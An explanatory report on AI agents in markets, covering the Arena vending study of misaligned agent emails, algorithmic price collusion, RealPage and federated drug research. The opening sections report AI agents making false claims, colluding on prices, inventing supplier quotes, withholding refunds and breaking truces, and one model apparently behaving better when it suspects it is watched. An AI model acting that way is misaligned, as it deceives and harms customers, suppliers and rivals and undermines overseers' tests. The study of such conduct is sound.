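About 65 per cent of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, and about 21 per cent were attempts at collusion. A language model listed the checkable statements in each email, and an ordinary program compared them with the simulator's records to find the false ones.

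Most of the false claims were about the past. Agents wrongly described 137 payments and 70 product transfers. They could have checked all the payments against their bank records, and in 73 per cent of cases they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. Transfers were harder to check because the inventory tools showed only current stock.

It isn't clear how many of these claims were lies. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that judged the emails, also read a summary of the agent's reasoning before each email. It found no stated intention to deceive in any of the 131 false-claim emails it could check this way. It confirmed intent in 33 of 87 emails with other kinds of misalignment, mostly cases of collusion. The summaries can leave things out, so these counts of intent are minimums. It also found 69 emails that looked innocent but followed reasoning about misleading the recipient.

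Li and colleagues don't think confusion explains everything. They point out that agents kept 56.9 per cent of their promises to send money or goods in misaligned emails, compared with 31.5 per cent in neutral ones. This suggests that the agents were able to do what they wrote. But the misaligned emails contained only 58 promises, and an agent that delivers the crisps it promised may still have been wrong about last week's payment. Without the false claims, the overall rate of misaligned emails falls to 4.4 per cent, with at least one in 17 of the 20 simulations.

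Because an AI model judged the emails, Li and colleagues repeated the whole process with judges from Google and OpenAI, which flagged 11.5 and 10.4 per cent of emails respectively. All three judges flagged 7.4 per cent, and at least one flagged 16.6 per cent. The original judge, Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 13 models running businesses. It flagged 38.1 per cent of its own emails, the highest rate for any model, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself.

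The comparison with human judgement is weaker. One researcher labelled 50 emails by hand, and the judge reading the text alone caught only 57 per cent of those the researcher considered misaligned. The true rate could be well above or below 12.6 per cent, but the replications make it unlikely that one biased judge produced the whole result.

### When agents send misaligned emails

An agent was more likely to send a competitor a misaligned email if that competitor had recently sent it one. If at least one of the last five emails from the competitor was misaligned, the odds that the agent's next email to it would be misaligned were 1.65 times as high, enough to turn a 10 per cent chance into about 15.5 per cent. The link also held when Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself, with an odds ratio of 1.42, so it doesn't just reflect some agents behaving worse than others.

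Low stock was associated with a ratio of 1.58, but this finding is less certain. Counting only the emails that all three judges flagged lowered the ratio to 1.10 (interval 0.71 to 1.70). In an exploratory breakdown, low stock was linked to manipulation but not to false claims. An agent that is short of stock may press a competitor for goods, or it may write carelessly because it has more to deal with.

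The odds of an email being misaligned also fell by about 10 per cent every 30 days over the year. Li and colleagues had expected them to rise, partly because people often stop cooperating towards the end of a repeated game, as Yao and colleagues' agents did.

More capable models did not behave better or worse. The rate varied from 3.5 to 38.1 per cent between models, but it was unrelated to how much money a model made when it ran a business alone (a rank correlation of −0.07). Stronger models also didn't single out weaker ones. This comparison included only 12 models, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

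These are all associations in records of past runs. To show that a dishonest email causes a dishonest reply, researchers would have to insert such emails at random and compare the replies.

### Competing and trading alone

Li and colleagues compared the profits of 12 of the models in the Arena, where they had competitors, with their profits in the single-agent version. The average profit was $1,447 in the Arena and $3,076 alone, and nine of the 12 models earned less in the Arena.

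Ordinary price competition would produce such a fall even if every email were honest, and customers may have gained from it. The comparison also covers only business results, such as profit and survival. An agent that trades alone has no competitors to email, so there is no rate of misaligned emails to compare with the 12.6 per cent.

### Differences between models in 2026

In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026), Andon Labs reports that it had earlier seen deception and power-seeking from three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but found neither in Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors, and it made less money.

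In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the behaviour of the earlier models. Andon Labs thinks training can reward bad behaviour while leaving a model inclined to avoid seeing itself as bad, so it makes excuses for what it does. This is an interpretation of the model's written reasoning, which may not show what caused the behaviour.

Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic had just announced that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models, according to TechFeed's summary of a RuntimeWire article. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in Andon Labs' tests, the model invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. It once noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman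 Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar schemes. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

Some reports confuse Opus 5's single-agent results with its results against other models. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance in a contest with two other models. TechFeed's summary gives that figure, $11,181.87 before rounding, as the average of five single-agent runs. The model that broke the most truces didn't win the Arena round of 24 July. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

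Invented quotes hurt suppliers and withheld refunds hurt customers, but a broken price agreement hurts the other sellers and can benefit customers. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of how Sol broke one such agreement. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance to take its rivals' customers. In a count of broken truces, this price cut is misconduct, although a competition authority would worry more about the agreement.

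The behavior of Anthropic's models moved back and forth within three months. This fits Li and colleagues' older data, in which rates of misaligned email varied more than four times as much between models from the same developer as between the developers' averages. So a buyer can't infer how a new model will behave from the company's name or from the previous version. Andon Labs' accounts are less systematic than that study, though, and each depends on a few runs and on which competitors took part.

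### Would models do this in a real business?

A common objection to the Arena is that models may detect that it is a simulation. Deceiving an imaginary competitor harms nobody, and a model might treat it like bluffing in poker. If so, the Arena's results would exaggerate how badly the same model would behave with real customers and suppliers.

The error could also go the other way, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes the better-behaved Opus 4.8 as "Scared of getting caught". If the model held back because it suspected someone was watching, it might not do so when running a business unsupervised.

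The objection applies most strongly to deliberate schemes, such as Sol's price floor. It applies much less to wrong statements about past payments, since an agent may misread its own bank records whether or not it thinks the money is real. Those statements make up a large share of the 12.6 per cent. To measure the effect directly, researchers could run the same businesses with prompts that call them real or simulated, and sort the results by whether the model's reasoning mentions a test.

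Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a real kiosk that Anthropic staff and *Wall Street Journal* reporters let Claude run with $1,000. Claude bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. The kiosk had no competitor nearby, so the case isn't evidence about competition, but it shows that an AI shopkeeper can fail through bad judgement as well as ruthlessness.

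The Arena also scores agents only on profit. A real shop that cheats its customers may lose them, be sued or face a regulator, whereas for an agent scored on one year's profit, a refund is mainly a cost. The wording of the instruction may matter too. According to the full headline of Futurism's article, the agents were told to maximise profits "at all costs". Such an instruction doesn't mention deception or collusion, so Li and colleagues' search of the prompts would not have caught it, but it could still encourage both. An owner who cares about honesty could add a rule against false claims, and a useful follow-up would test how much the rule reduces false claims and how much it lowers profit.

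### The missing cooperative condition

Neither El and Zou nor Li and colleagues ran the same models with a shared goal. The Arena has rounds for teams of agents, but Li and colleagues left them for later work, and the teams in those rounds still compete with each other. A closer comparison would change only the scoring, so that every agent's score is the four machines' combined profit.

Such a run might reduce only some kinds of misconduct. Agents that share a score would have little reason to deceive or threaten one another, but they would probably still make honest mistakes about past payments. They would also have more reason to keep prices high, as in the two-seller market. If emails that harm customers became more common as emails that harm other agents became rarer, a single rate for all misaligned emails could stay the same or fall even though customers were paying more.

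## What happens in real markets when people and firms use AI against rivals?

The vending agents that tried to fix prices put their proposals in emails, where researchers could find them. Ordinary pricing software reads competitors' prices and sets its own without sending any emails. A shop owner buys it to do better than a rival, but if both shops use it, the two programs may keep prices high together at their customers' expense.

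Rivals may also compete just as hard without producing anything useful. AI can help everyone applying for the same job write a better application, but only one of them can get it.

### How two programs learn not to undercut

Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. High prices alone don't prove it, because a seller may have failed to notice that a lower price would earn more. Collusion also requires sellers to reward one another for high prices and punish price cuts, so that undercutting isn't worthwhile.

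In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple learning programs would arrive at such a scheme by themselves. Two programs set prices simultaneously in each period. They had no instruction to collude, no way to communicate and no prior knowledge of the market.

The programs used Q-learning, a form of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each possible price, given the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 possible pairs, so each table held 3,375 estimates.

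After each period, the program corrects one estimate by averaging the old estimate with a new value, which is the profit it just earned plus the discounted best estimate for its new situation. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.34 and the best estimate for the new situation is 5.5. If the new value has a weight of 0.15 and profit one period later counts for 95 per cent of profit now, the corrected estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 5.5), or about 5.08. At first the program mostly picks prices at random, and over time it increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

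Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0 per cent is what sellers earn when they compete as if they met only once, and 100 per cent is what a monopolist who owned both firms would earn. The programs' profits ended up between 70 and 90 per cent in all the learning settings the researchers tried.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. In a typical case, both were charging 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to supply. In the next period, the other program lowered its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

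Unlike the two sellers in the earlier example, the programs never learned to punish an undercut forever. They still occasionally tried random prices during training, so a pair that punished forever would soon have been stuck in a price war.

Two further tests support the view that punishment keeps the price up. When the programs gave little weight to future profit, their gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. Programs that had no record of past prices, and so couldn't punish, also earned little more than competing sellers would. Adding sellers weakened collusion but did not end it. The gain was 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

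The experiment's main weakness is how long the programs took to settle down. In a mid-range setting, they needed 850,000 periods on average. At one price change a minute, that is more than a year and a half, and a real shop would lose money on the random prices the programs set for much of that time. Prices did start to rise much earlier.

Economists also disagree about whether results like these are collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews research in which similar high prices came from programs that had explored too little to learn that undercutting was profitable. Customers pay the same either way, but a seller with better software could exploit programs that have merely learned badly, and competition might then bring prices down. That is harder if the programs are colluding and respond to every price cut with a price war.

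### Language models need no long training

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested language models in almost the same market. Two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. They received past prices and their own sales and profits, and wrote short plans for their next turn. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

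The researchers compared two wordings of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and added that a price below the competitor's will typically sell more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. When the researchers asked, agents given the first wording also answered that a lower price sells more, so the difference did not come from missing knowledge.

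The agents' plans suggested that the agents were trying to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's written reasoning may not drive its choices, so the researchers tested whether it did. They rewound runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had without the change.

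Fish and colleagues' August 2026 version reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2. Two agents can therefore reach high prices within a few hundred periods, without the long and costly training that makes Q-learning impractical. They also did this without the advice on cooperation that Yao and colleagues' bidding agents had needed. The agents' starting points may partly explain the high prices. Yao and colleagues' agents stayed near their opening bids, and in Lee's experiments the model that opened at the highest price also settled at the highest price.

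### Sellers with different software

In both experiments the two sellers were identical, but real competitors buy different software and have different goals. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested these differences one at a time, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by changing the time horizon in its prompt.

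| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on competitors' past prices | 7% |
| Larger model and smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Language model and Q-learning program that still adapts | 8% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Differences in patience and data weakened collusion, as theory predicts. A short-sighted seller cares little about future punishment, and a seller who can't see a competitor's past prices can't tell when to punish. A difference in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

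The result for three sellers looks odd, since collusion should be harder with more sellers. Part of the rise from 22 to 36 per cent may be because the percentages are measured from the competitive price, which usually falls as sellers are added. The same high price is then a larger percentage above it.

Lee tested the difference between AI suppliers, which matters more to regulators. Four sellers used low-cost models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Lee tested every combination in which all four sellers used the same model, two pairs used different models, or each seller used a different one. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods. On a scale from competition (0 per cent) to monopoly (100 per cent), groups of four Claude sellers reached 79 per cent, groups of four Gemini sellers 72 per cent and groups of four DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent.

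The GPT sellers showed no collusive gain, but their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, where so many customers stopped buying that profits fell. A measure of collusion based on profit can therefore be low even when customers pay more than a monopolist would charge.

Using models from different suppliers did not generally reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets using the same models, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini kept prices high but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in mixed markets, because its competitors charged a few cents less and it rarely responded.

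Lee also describes a similar result from *Institutional AI* (2026), in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Banning collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. However, Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini agents did respond to an instruction to avoid collusion. The markets and models differed, so an owner can't tell from either result whether one line in a prompt will be enough.

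### Petrol stations in Germany

The customers in these experiments are simulated with formulas. The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to stations' margins, the difference between the price of fuel and its wholesale cost.

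No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from each station's pricing record. They looked for structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes, in measures that indicate automated pricing. For example, a station would show a break if it had always been slow to change its price and then abruptly began reacting to every price change nearby. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software became available.

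Comparing stations with and without the software could mislead, because managers who already expect higher margins may be more likely to buy it. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions made at the brands' headquarters. When a headquarters adopts the software, the brand's stations become more likely to use it for reasons that have little to do with local conditions. The researchers estimated the software's effect using only the differences in adoption that came from these decisions.

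In the 2020 version of the study, Assad found that margins rose by an average of 9 per cent, but only at stations with competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. Lee reports the same pattern for pairs of stations in the published 2024 version.

A 28 per cent rise in margin raises the price by a much smaller percentage. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, the driver pays a little over 2 cents more, or about 1.6 per cent.

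The study's most persuasive evidence comes from stations with no competitors. If the software only predicted demand better or followed wholesale prices more closely, it should have helped these stations too. Adoption did not raise their margins, which suggests that the software changed how stations competed.

It is less clear that they colluded. The researchers knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the petrol brands or software firms. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, wrote in 2023 only that adoption "may have softened competition". Prices can also rise without any scheme to punish price cuts. Lee cites work by Brown and MacKay in which one seller's faster pricing technology raises all sellers' prices. A slower seller has little reason to cut its price if it knows the faster one will match the cut within minutes.

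### Landlords and RealPage

RealPage, a software company in Texas, sells landlords a program that recommends rents. Renters sued the company and its customers, alleging that competing landlords supplied private data on rents and occupancy, then used recommendations based on one another's data to raise rents above competitive levels. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

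Coordinating on prices usually breaks US competition law only if rivals agreed to do it. Separate programs that learn to avoid a price war just by reacting to public prices may never make such an agreement. If landlords share private data through one company, a prosecutor has more evidence of one. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the theory behind the government's case, though their agents had unequal access to past prices, not to confidential leases.

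The US Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' non-public data to calculate rents and training its models on active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settles with DOJ, agrees to stop sharing nonpublic pricing data* (2025). It also agreed not to report rental data to subscribers for any area smaller than a state. The deal included no fine and no finding of wrongdoing, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ settles RealPage case* (2025).

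Dixon (2026) reported on 19 May 2026, in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved the Justice Department's deal with RealPage. RealPage then argued that the deal also ended the states' claims. In September the states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Monterose (2026), in *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

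On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million in renters' own lawsuits against 41 landlords and property managers. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that about $222 million will remain after lawyers' fees and similar costs, but before the cost of administering the settlements. Claims against RealPage itself and the remaining defendants continue, as IBTimes UK and Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* report. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) describes the case as settled, which is true only for the 41 landlords and property managers.

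How much renters lost is still in dispute. The plan for dividing the settlement fund uses estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the local market, or $30 to $195 on a monthly rent of $1,500. The landlords agreed to pay into the fund while denying wrongdoing, and the court has not ruled on the allegations.

Any such estimate depends on what rents would have been without the software, which nobody observed. Landlords may have been more likely to buy the software in cities where rents were rising anyway, which would make the overcharge look too large. If other landlords raised their rents to follow RealPage's customers, comparing the two groups would make the overcharge look too small.

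A firm can't use its pricing software's independence as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He meant that a firm must understand how its pricing technology works. But it is still unclear whether a firm breaks the law just by knowingly using a program that avoids price wars.

### More effort for the same prize

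Pricing software harms customers when rivals stop competing. In a positional contest, where the prize is fixed and only effort relative to rivals decides who wins, the waste comes from competition itself.

Suppose two firms bid for a contract worth 100. Each page of a bid costs *c* to write, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the pages submitted. If firm A writes *a* pages and firm B writes *b*, A expects to receive 100*a*/(*a* + *b*) and pays *ca*. One more page raises A's expected prize by about 100*b*/(*a* + *b*)², so A keeps writing until that gain equals *c*. The firms are alike, so *a* = *b* in equilibrium, and the gain becomes 100/(4*a*). Each firm therefore writes 100/(4*c*) pages.

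When a page costs 1, each firm writes 25 pages and spends 25. If AI halves the cost to 0.5, each firm writes 50 pages and still spends 25. Each still wins half the time and expects a profit of 25, so neither firm gains, and the client has twice as much to read.

Both firms nevertheless have good reason to use the AI. If only A uses it, A writes about 44 pages and B about 22. A then wins two times in three. Its expected profit rises from 25 to about 44, while B's falls to about 11. B can get back to 25 only by using the AI too.

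Any fee for the AI is therefore a loss to both. The table shows each firm's expected profit if the fee is 5.

| | B uses AI | B does without |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses AI** | A 20, B 20 | A 39.4, B 11.1 |
| **A does without** | A 11.1, B 39.4 | A 25, B 25 |

The bidders face a prisoner's dilemma like the two sellers', but here cooperation between the rivals would benefit an outsider. If both bidders agreed to keep their bids short, the client would save time, as long as the extra pages contain nothing useful.

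In such a contest, cheaper effort helps society only to the extent that people other than the contestants can use what it produces. Suppose each unit of effort is a safety test of a new product instead of a page in a bid. By the same arithmetic, halving the cost of a test doubles the number of tests from 50 to 100, and the firms spend no more than before. Customers benefit from the extra tests even though neither firm improves its odds of winning.

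The total waste grows with the number of contestants. With ten firms instead of two, each spends only 9, but together they spend 90 to win a prize of 100. The result also depends on the prize staying the same size. If better bids persuaded the client to order more, the extra orders would make up for part of the spending.

### Job applications

Job applications resemble this contest because many applicants compete for one post. Employers also learn something about applicants from their applications, because a good one takes effort that may be easier for people who suit the job. Economists call such an application a signal.

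Suppose 20 able and 80 less able people apply for a job. An able applicant knows the work and can write a letter tailored to the job in one hour, while a less able applicant needs four. Everyone's time is worth $20 an hour, and the better chance of being hired is worth $60. The able applicants write the letter because it costs them $20 each, and the others don't because it would cost them $80. An employer who picks anyone with a tailored letter gets an able worker.

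Then a language model cuts the task to 15 minutes for everyone. The letter now costs $5, so all 100 applicants send one, and an employer who picks at random among them has a one-in-five chance of getting an able worker. The letters no longer help anyone stand out, but applicants keep writing them because leaving one out may look careless. Together the letters cost $500, up from $400 when only the able applicants wrote them.

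The odds change here, unlike in the contest between two equal bidders. An able applicant's chance of getting the job falls from one in 20 to one in 100, while a less able applicant's rises from zero to one in 100. The employer is also worse off, because it loses information about applicants' ability and has to spend more on tests and interviews to recover it.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, study this loss of signalling value in the labour market, and *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) looks for evidence of it in cover letters. In theory, a well-tailored letter should raise an applicant's chances less once language models are widely available. Such a change wouldn't by itself show that employers hire worse people, because they may have replaced the letter with something better, such as a trial task, or the kinds of jobs on offer may have changed at the same time. To measure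 the harm, researchers need to know how able the applicants were or how well those hired performed.

The old signal may also have been unfair. A programmer who writes awkward English might need four hours to write a letter and still be the best person for the job. The language model removes an obstacle that had nothing to do with her programming. The effect of AI on hiring depends on what the letter used to measure. Employers lose a lot of information if the job consists of writing letters, but they could lose little for many other jobs.

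### When rivalry helps customers

Rivalry also makes sellers pass savings on to customers. In the two-seller market, suppose AI cuts the cost of an item from $1 to $0.80 and the sellers can choose any price. If they keep undercutting each other, the price falls from just above $1 to just above $0.80, and 100 customers save about $20 in total. If both shops have the same owner and customers will still pay $3, the price stays at $3 and the owner keeps the $20.

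Lee's simulated market shows more fully what competition is worth. Four sellers with a cost of 1 would charge 1.33 if they competed and 2.05 if they acted as a monopolist. At the higher price, the share of customers who buy nothing rises from under 2 per cent to almost 24 per cent. The market's demand formula implies that customers lose about 0.66 each while the sellers gain only 0.48 per customer, a net loss of about 0.18.

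AI sellers can deliver these benefits. In Keppo and colleagues' study, two short-sighted AI sellers charged roughly the competitive price, and five patient ones charged only 3 per cent above that. But in the German duopolies where one station adopted the software, margins stayed the same, so drivers there did not benefit from a price war.

None of the pricing experiments let sellers improve their products, so they can't show whether using AI against rivals leads to better ones. Studies of profit margins can also miss benefits to customers. Suppose AI lowers a firm's cost from $1.30 to $1.20 and the firm cuts its price from $1.40 to $1.35. Its margin rises from 10 cents to 15, yet its customers pay less.

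Fish and colleagues cite 2026 research by Adams and others, which found that markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That growth could come from higher prices or from lower costs, and the difference matters to customers. Lower costs are a less likely explanation for the petrol stations, because pricing software doesn't change what a station pays for fuel.

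## What do firms gain when they use AI to collaborate?

Competing firms can still gain by doing some of their research together. Each large drug company, for example, has decades of private laboratory results that would help its rivals train better AI models, but none wants to hand its results over. Federated learning lets them collaborate without doing so, because each company trains a model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model.

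Within a firm, employees and AI systems also work towards a shared goal, and researchers have measured whether they do better together than apart.

### Ten drug companies train one model

MELLODDY was a three-year European project, completed in 2022, in which ten drug companies jointly trained models to predict how a molecule would behave in laboratory tests, such as whether it would act on a certain protein or be toxic. Companies use such predictions to decide which molecules to make. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the official EU report on the project, puts the average cost of bringing one drug to market at €1.9 billion, and only 11 per cent of the candidates that enter clinical trials win approval.

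The project's main scientific paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports more than 2.6 billion data points on over 21 million molecules and 40,000 assays, or laboratory tests. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) says that only about 100 million of these came from the main tests, which mostly tried each molecule at several concentrations. The rest came from cruder, less informative screening, which helped to train some of the models but was not used to score them. Even with all 2.6 billion data points, a table of every molecule against every test would be only about 0.3 per cent full.

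Each company's model had two parts, a trunk and a head. The trunk turned a molecule's structure into a list of numbers, and all ten companies trained it together. The head used those numbers to predict the results of the company's own tests, and it never left the company. In each round of training, every company worked out how to adjust the trunk to reduce the errors on its own data. A central server added up the ten adjustments and sent back the total, which each company used to update its copy of the trunk.

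The adjustments themselves can reveal secrets, so the companies disguised them. Suppose three companies want to change one number in the trunk by 2, 5 and −1, which add up to 6. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one company adds to its adjustment and the other subtracts. If the secret numbers are 40 for the first and second companies, 9 for the first and third, and 15 for the second and third, the companies send 51, −20 and −25. These still add up to 6, but none reveals a company's adjustment. MELLODDY's companies also added a secret number that only they knew, so the server couldn't read the total either.

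The companies kept the original drawings of their molecules off the platform, as well as the names and biological targets of their tests. They also had to hide which of their molecules resembled a rival's, according to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*. A close resemblance could show that two companies were working on the same kind of drug.

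### How large were the gains?

All ten companies got better models than they could train on their own data alone. Oldenhof and colleagues report that the joint models typically closed 4 per cent of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one when sorting molecules into active and inactive, and 2 per cent when predicting the strength of an effect.

The companies' own models already scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1 on the sorting task, according to the review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. Closing 4 per cent of the gap to a perfect score would raise a model from 0.70 to 0.712. On the second task the starting scores were only 0.3 to 0.4, and a model at 0.35 would rise to about 0.363.

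The joint models could also make confident predictions about more kinds of molecules. Oldenhof and colleagues put this gain at 10 per cent and the cancer review at 12 per cent, while *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a former student of the project's leader, gives a median of 5.5 per cent. These figures may be closer than they look, because if a company's own model was confident about half of all molecules, closing 10 per cent of the remaining gap would add 5 percentage points.

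The blog post points out that 5.5 per cent of a million molecules is 55,000 more molecules with a usable prediction. But most of the new confident predictions were that a molecule would do nothing. Such predictions save a company the cost of making and testing those molecules without finding it a drug.

Gains were markedly larger for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a molecule, possibly because companies run similar tests whatever disease they are working on, so one company's results are more useful to the others. Adding data kept improving the models, but by less and less.

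The computing for the final year cost about $1.2 million, far less than the cost of developing a single drug. That figure excludes staff, lawyers, the security audit and the work of converting ten companies' records into one format. The project scored its models on existing laboratory results, so its figures can't show whether the companies later found better drugs or found them faster.

### Predicting how a drug fits a protein

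A newer project shows larger gains on a different problem. OpenFold3 is an open-source counterpart to AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Both models learned from public structures. Only about 10,600 of the more than 240,000 structures in the main public archive contain an approved or experimental drug, according to *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* by Apheris, the company that runs the federated training.

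Five drug companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) trained OpenFold3 further on 20,167 of their private structures. They tested the resulting model on another 1,056 that they had kept out of the training.

| Share of test structures | OpenFold3 before | After joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between protein and molecule predicted with high quality | 35.6% | 52.1% |
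| Molecule placed correctly | 28.9% | 46.8% |

By Apheris' own figures, the joint model placed the molecule correctly in about 494 of the 1,056 structures, up from about 305. Apheris puts the model's lead over the best public model at 10 or 11 percentage points, depending on the measure.

The rise of 16.5 points in the first row includes more than the gain from collaborating, because the model in the "before" column had seen no private data. Johnson & Johnson, for example, could have captured part of the rise alone by training OpenFold3 on its own structures. Apheris says that the joint model also beat every version trained on a single company's data. That comparison supports collaboration, and a company deciding whether to join would need to know how large the joint model's lead was.

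The Russian business outlet Инк notes that the work has not been peer reviewed and that outside researchers can't freely test the model. The test structures also came from the same five companies as the training data, so the model may do less well on another company's molecules. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* explains that even correct predictions from models of this kind leave out the protein's movement and the water around it.

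Three of the five companies have since joined AstraZeneca in a second project, to train models that predict how tightly a molecule binds. Training began in September 2026, and Apheris expects the final models in early 2027, according to its *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind*. The companies' return is some evidence that they found the first project worthwhile, since they have no obvious reason to flatter Apheris.

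### Secrets, free riders and unequal gains

Federated learning is best at limiting the leakage of secrets. Oldenhof and colleagues found that someone who sees one company's undisguised adjustment to the shared model can tell, with over 90 per cent accuracy, whether that company trained on a particular molecule. A rival could use this to learn which drugs the company is working on. Once the companies' adjustments are disguised and added together, a rival can still discover that a company in the group used the molecule, but not which one.

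This protection depends on the size and stability of the group. In a project with only two companies, each would know that any molecule it hadn't used itself came from the other. In a larger group, if traces of a molecule disappeared when a company left halfway through, the others could tell that the molecule came from that company. Oldenhof and colleagues addressed this with a contract that lets companies join or leave only in groups. They rejected a stronger technical protection, adding random noise to the model, because it made the predictions too inaccurate.

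Free-riding is harder to prevent, because the companies face the same temptation as players in the public goods game. Suppose each of ten companies can contribute data that give every other company's model an improvement worth 1, at a loss of 3 in staff time and risk. If all ten contribute, each gains 9 from the others and loses 3. A company that contributes worthless data still gains 9 and loses almost nothing.

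The usual remedy is to exclude those who don't contribute. In Apheris' network, only the companies that take part in a project receive its model. According to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, Eli Lilly's TuneLab platform uses a similar exchange, in which other companies can use some of Lilly's models in return for letting Lilly train the models on their data. Exclusion reduces the free rider's 9 to 0, but only if the group can tell good data from bad.

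The disguise that protects secrets makes this harder by hiding what each company added. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that a company has no real incentive to sabotage the training, since corrupted data would damage its own model more than the others'. That argument doesn't cover a company that withholds its most valuable results. It could still use the shared trunk and later train its private head on them.

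Free-riding doesn't seem to have ruined MELLODDY. CORDIS reports that all ten companies contributed most of their accumulated research data. But the project had public funding and a fixed group of partners, and a commercial project might have neither.

Unequal gains are a related problem. A company with little data of its own may learn a great deal from the other nine, while the company with the most data may learn little and strengthen its rivals. A fair division of the benefits would take into account how much each company contributed. The standard economic measure of this is the Shapley value, the average improvement a member brings when it joins every possible combination of the other members. Ten companies can form 1,023 different groups, so calculating it exactly would mean training 1,023 models. It would also require seeing each company's separate contribution, which the disguise is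 meant to prevent.

MELLODDY's companies could choose how much weight to give each partner's adjustments. They found that the joint model did better when every data point counted equally than when they evened out the partners' influence. Counting data points equally gave companies with more data more influence over the trunk. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, the OpenFold3 companies instead trained in step so that they would contribute equally, and one company that wasn't ready could hold up the other four.

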